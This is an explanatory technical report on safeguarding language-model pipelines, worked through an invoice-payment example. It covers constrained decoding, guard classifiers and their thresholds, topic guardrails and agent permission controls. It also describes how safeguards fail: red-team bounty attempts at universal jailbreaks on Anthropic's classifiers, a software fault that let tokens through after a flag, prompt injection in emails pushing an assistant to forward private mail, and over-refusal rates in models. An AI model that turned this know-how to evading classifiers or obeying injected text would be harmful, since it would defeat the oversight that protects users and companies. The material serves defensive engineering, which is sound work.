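Suppose an invoice has no purchase order number but prints the supplier's own reference, "PO-88/A". The schema accepts either "PO" followed by six digits or the phrase "not stated", which is correct here. The model begins with "PO" with probability 0.9 and with "not" with probability 0.1. Without constraints after "PO", it copies the supplier's reference with probability 0.9 and writes six digits with probability 0.1. After "not", it always completes the phrase.

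With masking, both openings are allowed, so 90% of outputs begin with "PO". In those outputs, the mask then removes the hyphen and the model has to write six digits that the invoice does not contain, so the extractor returns an invented order number.

With retrying, 100 unconstrained outputs include 9 with six digits, 10 that read "not stated" and 81 that are invalid. About 47% of the 19 valid outputs contain an invented number. Retrying takes more than five calls per valid output on average, and no fixed number of calls is guaranteed to produce one.

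The gap can be much larger. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) use strings of five binary digits under the rule that a string starting with 0 must be all zeros, which leaves 17 valid strings. If a model writes every string equally often, 00000 should make up one in 17 of its valid outputs. With masking it makes up half, because half of the outputs begin with 0 and can then continue only with zeros.

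This happens because the mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach one. An exact correction would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely, goes on to finish a valid output. For the order number, this gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for "PO" and 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 for "not", the same proportions as retrying. *GrammarRL* (2026) notes that computing that chance exactly is generally impractical. Özgü and colleagues estimate it with a small extra model trained on 1,000 free outputs per grammar. On logic formulas and database queries, the distance from the exact result with their estimate was between a fifth and a quarter of the distance with masking. Their method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while a method that resamples during generation took up to 20 times as long. These corrections restore the model's original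 relative probabilities for valid outputs, which helps only if those probabilities favor good outputs.

### Evidence that a required format makes answers worse

The dispute goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, on reasoning and classification tasks. The models answered in free text, in free text that a second call converted to a set format, in a format requested in the prompt, or in JSON mode, which enforced valid JSON. JSON mode did worst on most of the reasoning tasks. On the classification tasks it did about as well as the other methods and sometimes better, which the researchers attribute to the smaller choice of answers.

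Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On a task that asked for the last letters of several words, joined together, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before doing any work. GPT-4o-mini, which could follow a full schema, lost much less. It solved 91.7% of school maths problems with the schema and 94.6% in free text, and it did slightly better on the letters task with the schema.

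In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a prompt asks for x in 3(2x − 1) = 81, and the schema has a single field for the answer, which leaves the model no room to work. With masking, the model returned a valid object containing 27, the result of the first step (dividing 81 by 3), instead of the right answer, 14. When the model first wrote a free draft and then filled in the schema with the draft in its context, it put nearly all its probability on 14. On school maths problems, drafting first raised the score of a model with one billion parameters from 15.2% to 39.0%.

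The case against masking looks strongest for small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 generated problems each, such as two-step sums and tracking an object as it changes hands. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in another a mask enforced a schema with only an answer field.

| Share of outputs | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced by masking |
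|---|---|---|
| Form fits the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer right, even if the form is broken | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Answer right and usable by software | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Form valid, answer wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

A pipeline can use only the outputs in the third row, where the two methods score almost the same. The last row shows a difference that still matters. Without the mask, more than a third of the outputs failed in a way the software could detect, so it could have asked again or referred them. With the mask, nearly nine in ten outputs had a valid form but a wrong answer.

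Ray also ran a test closer to a real pipeline, in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calls to a calendar tool. Every output was valid, whether the prompt asked for JSON or a mask enforced the schema, but 91.5% of the calls were correct with the prompt and only 48.0% with the mask. In 102 of the 104 failures with the mask, the only error was the length of the meeting. For example, one request for a 30-minute meeting became a call for 180 minutes, which the schema allowed because it required only a whole number of at least 1.

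### Separating the mask from the prompt

Comparing free text with masked JSON changes two things at once, because the prompt used with the mask also asks for a format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two effects by running the same prompt with and without the mask. On average across six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The mask also raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format.

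One of these three, GPT-5.4 nano, still failed badly when a mask forced it to write XML. Its accuracy on competition maths fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It did fine with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it for JSON only.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, published in October, go further and argue that masking cannot hurt if nothing else changes. Their proof needs only the formula above:

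1. Fix the prompt and whatever reasoning the model has already written, and consider the final answer.
2. Without masking, the model gives the right answer y* with probability p(y*).
3. With masking, if the schema allows y*, the probability is p(y*) divided by the product of the allowed masses.
4. Each mass is at most 1, so the result is at least p(y*). It is larger if the mask removed any token with positive probability along the way.

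In the matcher example, if "reject" is the right answer, the chance of getting it rises from 0.5 to 0.625. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, the mask doesn't change the output if it allows every token the model would have picked without it.

The proof assumes that the schema allows the right answer. If the schema excludes it, q(y*) is zero and masking guarantees a wrong answer. The proof also covers only masking of the answer. A mask that also restricts the reasoning may remove good lines of thought along with bad ones, and no general result holds. Nguyen and colleagues tested such a restriction by forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" on competition maths. Three models improved slightly, and another's score fell from 62.2% to 55.6%.

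Their experiments used eleven open models, ten to solve the tasks and one to extract answers from the other models' text. The prompt and the expected format were the same with and without the mask, and most runs used temperature zero. The researchers distinguish *format constraints*, which enforce only the structure, from *validity constraints*, which also use knowledge about the answer. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, the validity constraint required an answer of exactly four letters.

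| Model, and where it reasoned | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, free text before the JSON | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, free text before the JSON | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, free text before the JSON | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, inside the JSON | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% |

The largest gain that Nguyen and colleagues report for validity constraints is 17.4 points, for Llama. In one of their examples, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". The mask prevented it from ending the answer after three letters, so it wrote "oyaa".

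The jump from 23.1% to 86.7% in the last row depends on how the researchers scored outputs. They counted an output as wrong if it did not parse, even when it held the right answer inside code block marks. Stripping the marks would probably have produced some of this gain without constraints. The choice of format also matters. The same model scored 88.9% with every constraint on when it reasoned inside the JSON, and 92.8% when it reasoned in free text first. The difference was much larger for some smaller models, such as Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 9.8% inside the JSON and 65.2% with free text first.

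### How far the two 2026 results conflict

Ray's main experiment and the proof are mostly compatible. Ray's drop from 19.7% to 11.0% was measured by counting right answers inside broken outputs as correct, whereas Nguyen and colleagues would count them as wrong. When Ray counted only usable answers, the figures were 12.0% and 11.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

Both conditions in the calendar test produced valid outputs every time. If the mask allows everything the model would have written, the allowed mass is 1 at each step and masking changes nothing, so something other than the ideal mask must have caused the loss of 43.5 points. The prompts may have differed. The decoder may also have been stricter than the schema, since JSON leaves the order of fields and the spacing free and many decoders fix them. In that case, the mask blocked outputs that the checker would have accepted,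 and the proof's assumption failed. The software that runs the model matters too, as SmolLM2, another of Ray's models, scored differently on two serving programs. Ray attributes the loss to the whole path from prompt to decoder, which is what a developer gets after switching the feature on, while Nguyen and colleagues measured only the mask.

In Ray's tests, the schema lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters by 12.6 and 15.3 points, even among usable answers. SmolLM2 scored higher with the schema because it wrote poor JSON without it. Nguyen and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5 or a schema that leaves no room for reasoning, so it remains unclear from these studies whether a mask can hurt small models that must answer without reasoning first.

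The studies all support letting the model reason in free text and applying the mask only to the final answer. In a smaller study by Ray, with 20 problems per task type, this gave 40.7% usable answers, compared with 26.8% for the schema with only an answer field. Lee and colleagues had open models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2, but the method roughly doubles the tokens. Nguyen and colleagues tested a variant that switches the mask on partway through a single call and adds fewer than 15 tokens. The extractor mostly copies values, so masking its whole output may reduce accuracy only slightly. The matcher has to judge whether two descriptions mean the same goods, so it has more to gain from writing a few sentences of free text before its verdict.

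### When the schema leaves out the right answer

Computer code is a good test of the proof's assumption, because a programming language is hard to describe completely. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, studied a mask that enforces TypeScript's typing rules. The mask rejects some correct programs, such as those that refer to a function defined further down. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 82.3% of a standard set of programming problems without the mask and 72.3% with it. Unconstrained generation did at least as well in every configuration. When the mask blocked the code a model would normally write, the model continued into unlikely text and often kept generating until it reached the time or token limit.

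Biagiola and colleagues then varied how much of the language a syntax mask covered. With complete coverage, masking raised the share of working programs by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion parameters. With incomplete coverage, performance was up to 97% lower than with complete coverage.

Choosing the wrong words for the allowed values is a milder form of the same fault. In a small test by Nguyen and colleagues, the prompt asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points across four models. Developers should therefore use the same words in the schema as in the prompt.

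Validity constraints can also hide errors that a validator would have found. The four-letter rule works because every right answer to that task has four letters. The rule that an order number has six digits holds for the company's own records but not for what suppliers print. If a supplier leaves out a digit, a validator reports the five-digit number to the clerk, whereas a mask makes the extractor add a sixth digit. A decoder could also enforce the check digits in a bank account number, but then every misread account number would pass the calculation meant to expose misreadings. The schema should therefore contain rules about how to write a value and leave rules meant to catch mistakes to a validator.

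The schema should not list the supplier's open orders as the only permitted numbers, for the same reason that an error message should not list them.

### What the schema guarantees

When a masked output is complete, it is certain to parse, to contain the required fields with the right types, and to use only the listed values. The word "complete" is a real condition, because an output that reaches a token limit stops in the middle. The extractor and the payment agent show how much remains open:

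| Field | What the schema enforces | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | EUR, GBP or USD | The wrong one of the three |
| Total | A number with two decimal places | 1.25 in place of 1,250.00 |
| Order number | "PO" and six digits, or "not stated" | An invented number |
| Bank account | Letters and digits of the right length | A misread account, or a fraudster's account copied correctly |
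| Choice of tool | "prepare payment" or "refer to clerk" | A payment that the clerk should have seen |
| Note to the clerk | Text of at most 400 characters | A false claim, or a request copied from the email |

Checking the output against the company's records can catch many of the errors in the first four rows, but it can do much less about the note, because any sentence up to the limit is valid. A developer can reduce this problem by replacing the note with a list of reasons, such as "account not on file" or "total above order", which also leaves less room for a prompt injection to reach the clerk. The list then needs a value for unforeseen cases, because otherwise the payment agent has to give the clerk a listed reason even when none is true.

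## Classifiers that judge what a text means

A classifier can estimate which notes to the clerk are misleading. A schema or validator can't distinguish them from honest notes, because nobody has an exact definition of "misleading". Most classifiers used for this are *guard models*, which are language models with extra training in applying a policy to a text.

### From a written policy to a guard model

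Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* how Anthropic trains guard models from a plain-language policy called a constitution, which lists the kinds of text to restrict and similar kinds to permit. In an example about chemical weapons, the constitution restricts text on purifying controlled chemicals and permits text on household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The researchers consider the permitted list essential for limiting false blocks.

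For the notes in the invoice pipeline, the method would work like this:

1. The developer writes the policy. It permits notes that give the reason for a referral or quote the invoice. It forbids notes that press the clerk to approve a payment or claim that a manager already has.
2. A language model writes thousands of notes of each kind. Anthropic uses a model without the usual training to refuse, since an ordinary model would decline to write many of the forbidden examples.
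3. Software and other models translate and paraphrase the notes, and each note keeps its label. Another model writes examples designed to fool the classifier.
4. The developer adds harmless notes from real people. Anthropic collected its harmless texts from contractors and did not use customers' conversations.
5. The developer trains a model on the whole collection to output the label.

The classifier learns the policy only through these examples, so it may miss a kind of misleading note that the developer didn't anticipate and the generating model didn't produce. If the policy changes, the developer has to generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

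Some newer guard models avoid retraining by reading the policy together with each text. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents three models that take a list of labelled rules and return the labels of those that a recorded interaction broke. The middle-sized model was right in 89.3% of cases on one test set and 71.8% on another. Guard models are also vulnerable to prompt injection from the text they judge, so AdaGuard puts the rules in the system prompt and the text in a region marked as untrusted. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a similar design with a single policy file, which the researchers gave unchanged to four models from different makers. A company could change models without rewriting its rules.

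Meta's Llama Guard models are less flexible. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that they were trained and tested on fixed lists of harms, with six categories at first and 13 later. A general list of harms is unlikely to include "claims that a manager has approved the payment".

A guard that reads its policy also depends on how well that policy is written. *RePolicy* (2026) presents a guard that picks the relevant rules from a library of 358 clauses. Its developers advise against using it as the only control where the stakes are high, and recommend combining it with access control, logging and human oversight.

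### Scores and thresholds

A guard model usually produces a number *z*, which software converts into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and compares with the threshold. Suppose the developer runs the classifier on 100 misleading notes and 1,000 honest ones, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Misleading notes missed | Honest notes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 of 100 | 60 of 1,000 |
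| 0.5 | 9 of 100 | 20 of 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 25 of 100 | 1 of 1,000 |

Raising the threshold can never increase the number of false blocks or reduce the number of misses. Only a better classifier can improve both.

Developers often decide how many false blocks they can accept and take whatever rate of misses results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 work, sets most of its thresholds so that the classifier flags 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. With 10,000 harmless conversations, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. This rate holds in practice only if the collection resembles the texts that the classifier will receive. A threshold set on chat conversations may block far more than 0.1% of invoices.

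### How many flags are right

Suppose that 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million exchanges:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful exchanges | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless exchanges | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

Only 95 of about 1,095 flags are right, or roughly 9%. In general, if a share π of texts is harmful, and the classifier flags a share c of the harmful texts and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of flags that are right is

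πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

If 1 exchange in 100 were harmful, 91% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. If 1 in 10,000 were harmful, catching every harmful exchange would raise the share of correct flags only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-flag rate by 90% would raise it to 49%. For rare harms, a developer therefore gains more precision by reducing false flags than by reducing misses.

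How the software should handle a flag depends on this share. Blocking every flagged exchange may be acceptable if the harm is grave, because only 1 harmless exchange in 1,000 is blocked. If each flag goes to a person, the reviewer reads about eleven or twelve cases for each real one and may start approving them without much thought. The software can also send each flagged exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier, but this helps less if the two classifiers make the same mistakes.

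### Input, output, or the whole exchange

An input classifier checks text before it reaches the component. It can stop a harmful request before the component uses compute or takes any action, but it has to predict how the component would respond. An output classifier checks what the component wrote, so it can catch a bad output whether a user, a document or the model's own error caused it.

After each token the model writes, the output classifier that Sharma and colleagues trained estimates the probability that the complete text will be harmful. Generation stops if the estimate exceeds the threshold. If p_k is the estimate after k tokens, the training loss at every k is −log p_k when the complete text is harmful and −log(1 − p_k) when it is harmless, so the classifier learns to give a warning early. Early warnings matter in a chat window, where the user reads the text as it appears, but in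 a pipeline the next step can usually wait until the complete output has been classified.

Anthropic's 2025 design used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, and the output classifier never received the input. But the meaning of an output often depends on the question. "Yes, the second one is fine" might answer a question about letterheads or about which bank account to pay. The 2026 design uses an *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt and then the reply in that context. In general, a classifier should receive whatever a careful person would need to interpret the output. To judge a note to the clerk, for example, it should also receive the supplier's email. The email makes the prompt longer and exposes the classifier to untrusted text, so the classifier should return only a score.

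Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a classifier another text to check. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *TRACE* that this reasoning can contain harmful details even when the final answer is a refusal. This matters when a pipeline logs the reasoning or passes it to the next component.

### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They mainly target *universal jailbreaks*, strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in a field, because someone without expertise would need help with many steps.

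Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, no one got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a fault in the surrounding software let it send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the text. A test of a classifier should therefore include the software that acts on its output.

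The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues trained new classifiers with a policy on chemical weapons. In an automated test, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the new classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. Human testers spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype, not on this version.

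The 2026 paper compares four designs. It counts an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if the attack gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Compute, relative to the older design | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
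| One exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in about 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The older design had 0.019 vulnerabilities per thousand queries and the exchange classifier had 0.009, but these rates come from small counts. If the two designs were equally strong and every query had the same chance of success, a difference at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. The last row has a single vulnerability, so its true rate could be as high as 0.024 per thousand at 95% confidence, which is above the rate measured for the older design. Testers also took longer to find an attack that got all the questions answered by the exchange classifier. They found only one, after 100 hours, compared with four on the older design that took 27 hours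 each on average.

The reduction in compute is much clearer. In the two-stage design, a small model reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger model for the final decision. The small model can flag many harmless exchanges because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal. If it uses a third as much compute per exchange as the larger model, the two together use 1/3 + 1/10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger model on everything, and the small model accounts for 77% of that. Cunningham and colleagues report the same 77% share. They also used a newer model and more efficient software, and in total reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

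To reduce the computation further, they replaced the small model with a *probe*. When a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

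Training such a probe is difficult because the labels describe whole exchanges. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless paragraph before one turns harmful. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to score the shared opening at about 50%. The researchers therefore gave the highest-scoring tokens most of the weight in training, which lets the probe score harmless openings low. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd token could not cause a flag.

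In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the decision uses a weighted average of both scores. Their mistakes are less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so the average is more accurate than either score alone. But on its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did. Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a developer who uses a model through an API can't add a probe.

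Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for the final system in December 2025 by letting the classifiers score real traffic without blocking it. The rate in early 2025 was 0.38%, but the rebuilt older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement seems to come from better training and calibration rather than from the probe. Testers attacked the final system for over 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

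Anthropic ran these tests itself, on one narrow subject. The guarded model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first row of the table to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of model matters little, because earlier work suggests that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The testers' rewards and questions also changed. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

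Most people never discuss anything close to weapons chemistry, which helps keep false blocks rare. Notes to the clerk are harder to classify, because an honest note and a misleading one can differ by a single word.

### Open guard models

Developers who do not work at a model company can choose from many open guard models. Wu and colleagues, at a Saudi university and the oil company Aramco, tested 18 of them on English and Chinese texts. They measured each model by its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right (precision) and the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags (recall):

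F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Guard model (billions of parameters) | F1 on prompts | F1 on reasoning | F1 on final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (8) | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (8) | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8) | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20) | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| WildGuard (7) | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12) | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
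| ShieldGemma (9) | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |

Since 57% of the prompts are unsafe, a program that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of about 73. Both ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4 scored below that on prompts. ShieldGemma erred mostly by blocking safe texts, and Llama Guard 4 by missing unsafe ones. F1 doesn't distinguish between these errors, so a developer needs both error rates.

A high score can also overstate how reliable a classifier's flags are when unsafe prompts are rare. PolyGuard scored an F1 of 91 on a test set in which more than half the prompts were unsafe. It missed 9.6% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of the safe ones, the best balance in the test. At those rates, if 1 prompt in 1,000 were unsafe, only about 1% of the prompts it flagged would be unsafe.

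Wu and colleagues took their labels from a majority vote of three language models. People labelled only the texts for which none of the three could point to a passage that supported the verdict. The unsafe prompts came from the S-Eval collection. Several S-Eval authors also worked on YuFeng-XGuard, which may have given that model an advantage. For every guard that gives explanations, the overlap between its explanations and the passages that made a text unsafe was below 15%. Paraphrasing may explain part of this low overlap, but a reviewer should read the whole text and not just the part that a guard cites.

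Most of these guards look for harmful content. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, presents four open models that instead look for requests and outputs that could make an agent do damage. Its policy covers 185 kinds of threat, including prompt injection, password theft and requests that waste computing power. The models can write an analysis for an auditor, or skip it and pass their internal representation of the text to small classifiers, one for each type of risk. Skipping the analysis brings the time down to about 50 milliseconds. To cover a new risk, a developer trains another small classifier and leaves the main model unchanged. According to Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA*, adding these classifiers to Llama Guard 3 raised its F1 by 17.6 points on one of Ant Group's tests.

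Ant Group reports an F1 of at least 94% for all four models on the tests it built, and 91.3% for the largest on a test it adapted from five public collections. Wu and colleagues did not include these models, so the figures are the developer's own. The adapted test is easier than screening a real inbox, because where the original collections hid a malicious instruction inside a tool's result, the researchers gave the guard only the instruction. A guard in the invoice pipeline would have to find the instruction in a long email. The guard also judges one message at a time, so it does not cover threats that emerge over several steps.

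### Harmless texts that look harmful

A pest-control company's invoice may list rat poison, and a laboratory supplier's may list a bomb calorimeter, which measures the heat of burning. A classifier that reacts to alarming words will block both. XSTest, a 2024 test set, measures this kind of over-blocking with harmless prompts that contain such words, according to *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). A classifier's false-block rate on these prompts shows how far it considers context.

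Language models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless questions on sensitive subjects. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.84 between the two refusal rates, where 1 would mean that both rates put the models in the same order. False refusals also varied by subject. On average, the models refused 16.3% of the harmless questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history and politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities.

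A guard with a low average false-block rate can therefore still be useless for some users. An anti-racism charity would get far more false blocks than a bookshop using the same guard. The choice of test also matters, since the over-refusal scores in SSP-Bench had a weak negative correlation with scores on XSTest. A more useful test for the invoice pipeline would be to run the guard on a few thousand of last year's genuine invoices and measure the false-block rate for each type of supplier.

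### Keeping a component to its subject

A harmless answer can still break a company's rules. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that helps users set up a clinical research platform. If a user asks which treatment to choose, the assistant may breach regulations by answering, even if the answer is correct.

Lei and colleagues found that a system prompt does not reliably keep some models on one subject, and that a model that has answered one off-topic question is more likely to answer others in the same conversation. After such a lapse, the share of disguised off-topic questions that Llama-3.3 refused as a human-resources assistant fell from 69% to 3%. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters in the same role, the share fell from 95% to 70%. Letting a model reason before it answers did not reliably help. Across all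 the assistant roles, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused 93% of disguised questions with reasoning and 24% without it. But a similar Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters refused only 38% of openly unrelated questions with reasoning, down from 97% without it.

A classifier outside the component can read each message without the conversation that led to it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. A classifier checks each message before it reaches the agent and each reply before it reaches the user. It compares the text with plain-language lists and returns "allow" or "block". An *allowlist* describes what the agent is for, and a *blocklist* describes what it must reject.

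A language model drafts the allowlist from the agent's code, tools and product documents. The guardrail then runs on real traffic without blocking anything, so the developers can add legitimate requests they had forgotten.

Pal and colleagues compared several combinations on a test set for four assistants: office work, team chat, banking and travel. The hardest messages were ordinary requests sent to the wrong assistant, such as asking the banking assistant to book a hotel.

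| What the classifier received | Legitimate messages blocked | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 3.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% |
| Allowlist | 3.7% | 96.8% | 83.3% |
| Allowlist, revised once | 3.6% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Blocklist only | 8.7% | 87.2% | 14.5% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 8.2% | 99.2% | 96.8% |

The blocklist fails on out-of-scope messages because nobody can list every subject that an agent is not for. The agent's own job, which the allowlist describes, is much easier to define. Using both lists catches slightly more out-of-scope messages than the allowlist alone but blocks more than twice as many legitimate ones. If 500 of 10,000 messages were out of scope and the rest legitimate, adding the blocklist would stop about 16 more out-of-scope messages and 437 more legitimate ones.

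These results probably overstate the allowlist's accuracy. Pal and colleagues labelled the test messages using the same allowlist that the classifier enforced, and revised the list after studying its errors on the test, although they also checked the improvement on separate messages. In production, they report false blocks below 1% and misses below 2%, again measured by Uber itself.

The developers also had to choose a model that could answer within a tenth of a second, because each message is held until the model approves or rejects it. A model with 3 billion parameters was fast enough but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate messages. The model they chose approved 99% to 100% of legitimate messages but let through 15% of attacks, compared with 7% for slower models. The chosen model returns a single token, and software reuses the computation for the instructions and lists, which make up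 about 93% of each prompt.

A message can also be partly in scope, such as a supplier's email that contains an invoice and a question about next year's trade fair. The classifier blocked 92% of such mixed messages. If the company counts these messages as legitimate, the share of legitimate messages wrongly blocked rises from 3.6% to 17.1%. The company has to specify in the policy whether to allow mixed messages, because the classifier can't determine this on its own.

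Results elsewhere are much weaker. *Fence* (2026) tests a small model trained to detect off-topic queries for one application, using 200 queries, 46 of them off topic. The model's average F1 over the two classes was 0.66, against 0.45 for GPT-5.2. A program that approved every query would score 0.44, so GPT-5.2 was barely better than no guard. The test is small and its messages differ from Uber's, so the gap between their results does not show which method is better. It does suggest that developers should test an off-topic classifier on their application's own messages before trusting it.

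*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a gate trained only on in-scope messages. The gate learns what a model's internal activations normally look like on those messages, and rejects or reroutes messages that produce different activations. The paper warns that the gate could wrongly reject some groups of users more often than others, and recommends setting its threshold on representative traffic.

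The extractor and the matcher in the invoice pipeline hardly need a subject classifier, because their schemas leave no room for off-topic text. The payment agent's free-text notes do need one, as would an agent that answered suppliers' questions by email. A subject classifier is not enough for an agent that can also act. Persona Guardrail checks the user's message and the final reply but none of the tool calls in between, so an agent could make a forbidden payment and then report it in an acceptable reply.

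## Checks on the actions a component takes

Leaving an agent's tool calls unchecked can lead to what OWASP, an open community that publishes software security guidance, calls *excessive agency*. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the weakness that lets a system do damage when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause.

The entry names three root causes: tools the system does not need, permissions it does not need, and freedom to act without anyone's approval. In one example, an assistant summarises incoming email with a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email could make the assistant forward private messages to a stranger. A plugin that only reads mail, a read-only login, or a requirement that a person press "send" would each prevent this.

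Excessive agency ranked sixth in OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It ranks third in the edition that OWASP (2026) published on 3 August, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The September press release from OWASP (2026) quotes a supporter, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, as saying that expert judgement and incident records agree most clearly on this risk.

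### From the request to the effect

Suppose the payment agent outputs a call to "prepare payment" with an order number, an amount and a bank account. Four controls can act before the money moves:

1. The software that runs the agent keeps a list of available tools. It describes them to the model and runs only calls that name one of them. If the list has no tool for editing supplier records, a call to edit one does nothing.
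2. A validator checks the arguments, which are the values in the call, as it would check the extractor's fields.
3. Code makes a permission decision, which is to allow the call, refuse it or ask a person. Valid arguments can still be wrong for this agent at this moment, such as an account that belongs to a different supplier from the one that sent the invoice.
4. The function runs in a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts which files it can open and which network addresses it can reach. The sandbox matters most for the program that turns attachments into text, because a malicious attachment could exploit a fault in it.

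The call then reaches the accounting system. OWASP recommends that this system check authorisation for every request, instead of relying on a model to decide what is allowed. The agent's login might allow it to create payments but not to change a supplier's bank account. That restriction holds even if all four earlier controls fail.

OWASP also advises against open-ended tools where narrower ones would do. If an agent needs to save a file, a tool that only writes files is safer than one that runs any command on the computer. Code can also check the narrow tool's argument by comparing the file's location with a list of permitted folders. The general tool's argument is a program, and code cannot always predict what a program will do.

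### Why the right permissions change with the task

Most software does the same kind of work each time it runs, so a programmer can apply least privilege once, by listing the permissions the job requires. But an agent's needs depend on its current task, and a permission that fits one task may be far too broad for the next.

Suppose the company has 300 suppliers, with an average of 10,000 euros left on each one's open orders. The payment agent handles invoices from all of them, so if the developer sets its permissions once, they must cover 3 million euros. The invoice it is reading now may concern a single order with 4,000 euros left. If text in this invoice takes control of the agent, the standing permissions let it make early or excessive payments to all 300 suppliers. A permission that covers only this invoice limits the damage to one supplier and 4,000 euros.

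Ordinary code can create a temporary payment permission when an invoice arrives. It looks up the order, allows one payment of up to the order's remaining amount to the account on file, and cancels the permission after that payment or after ten minutes. The agent has no tool for extending the permission.

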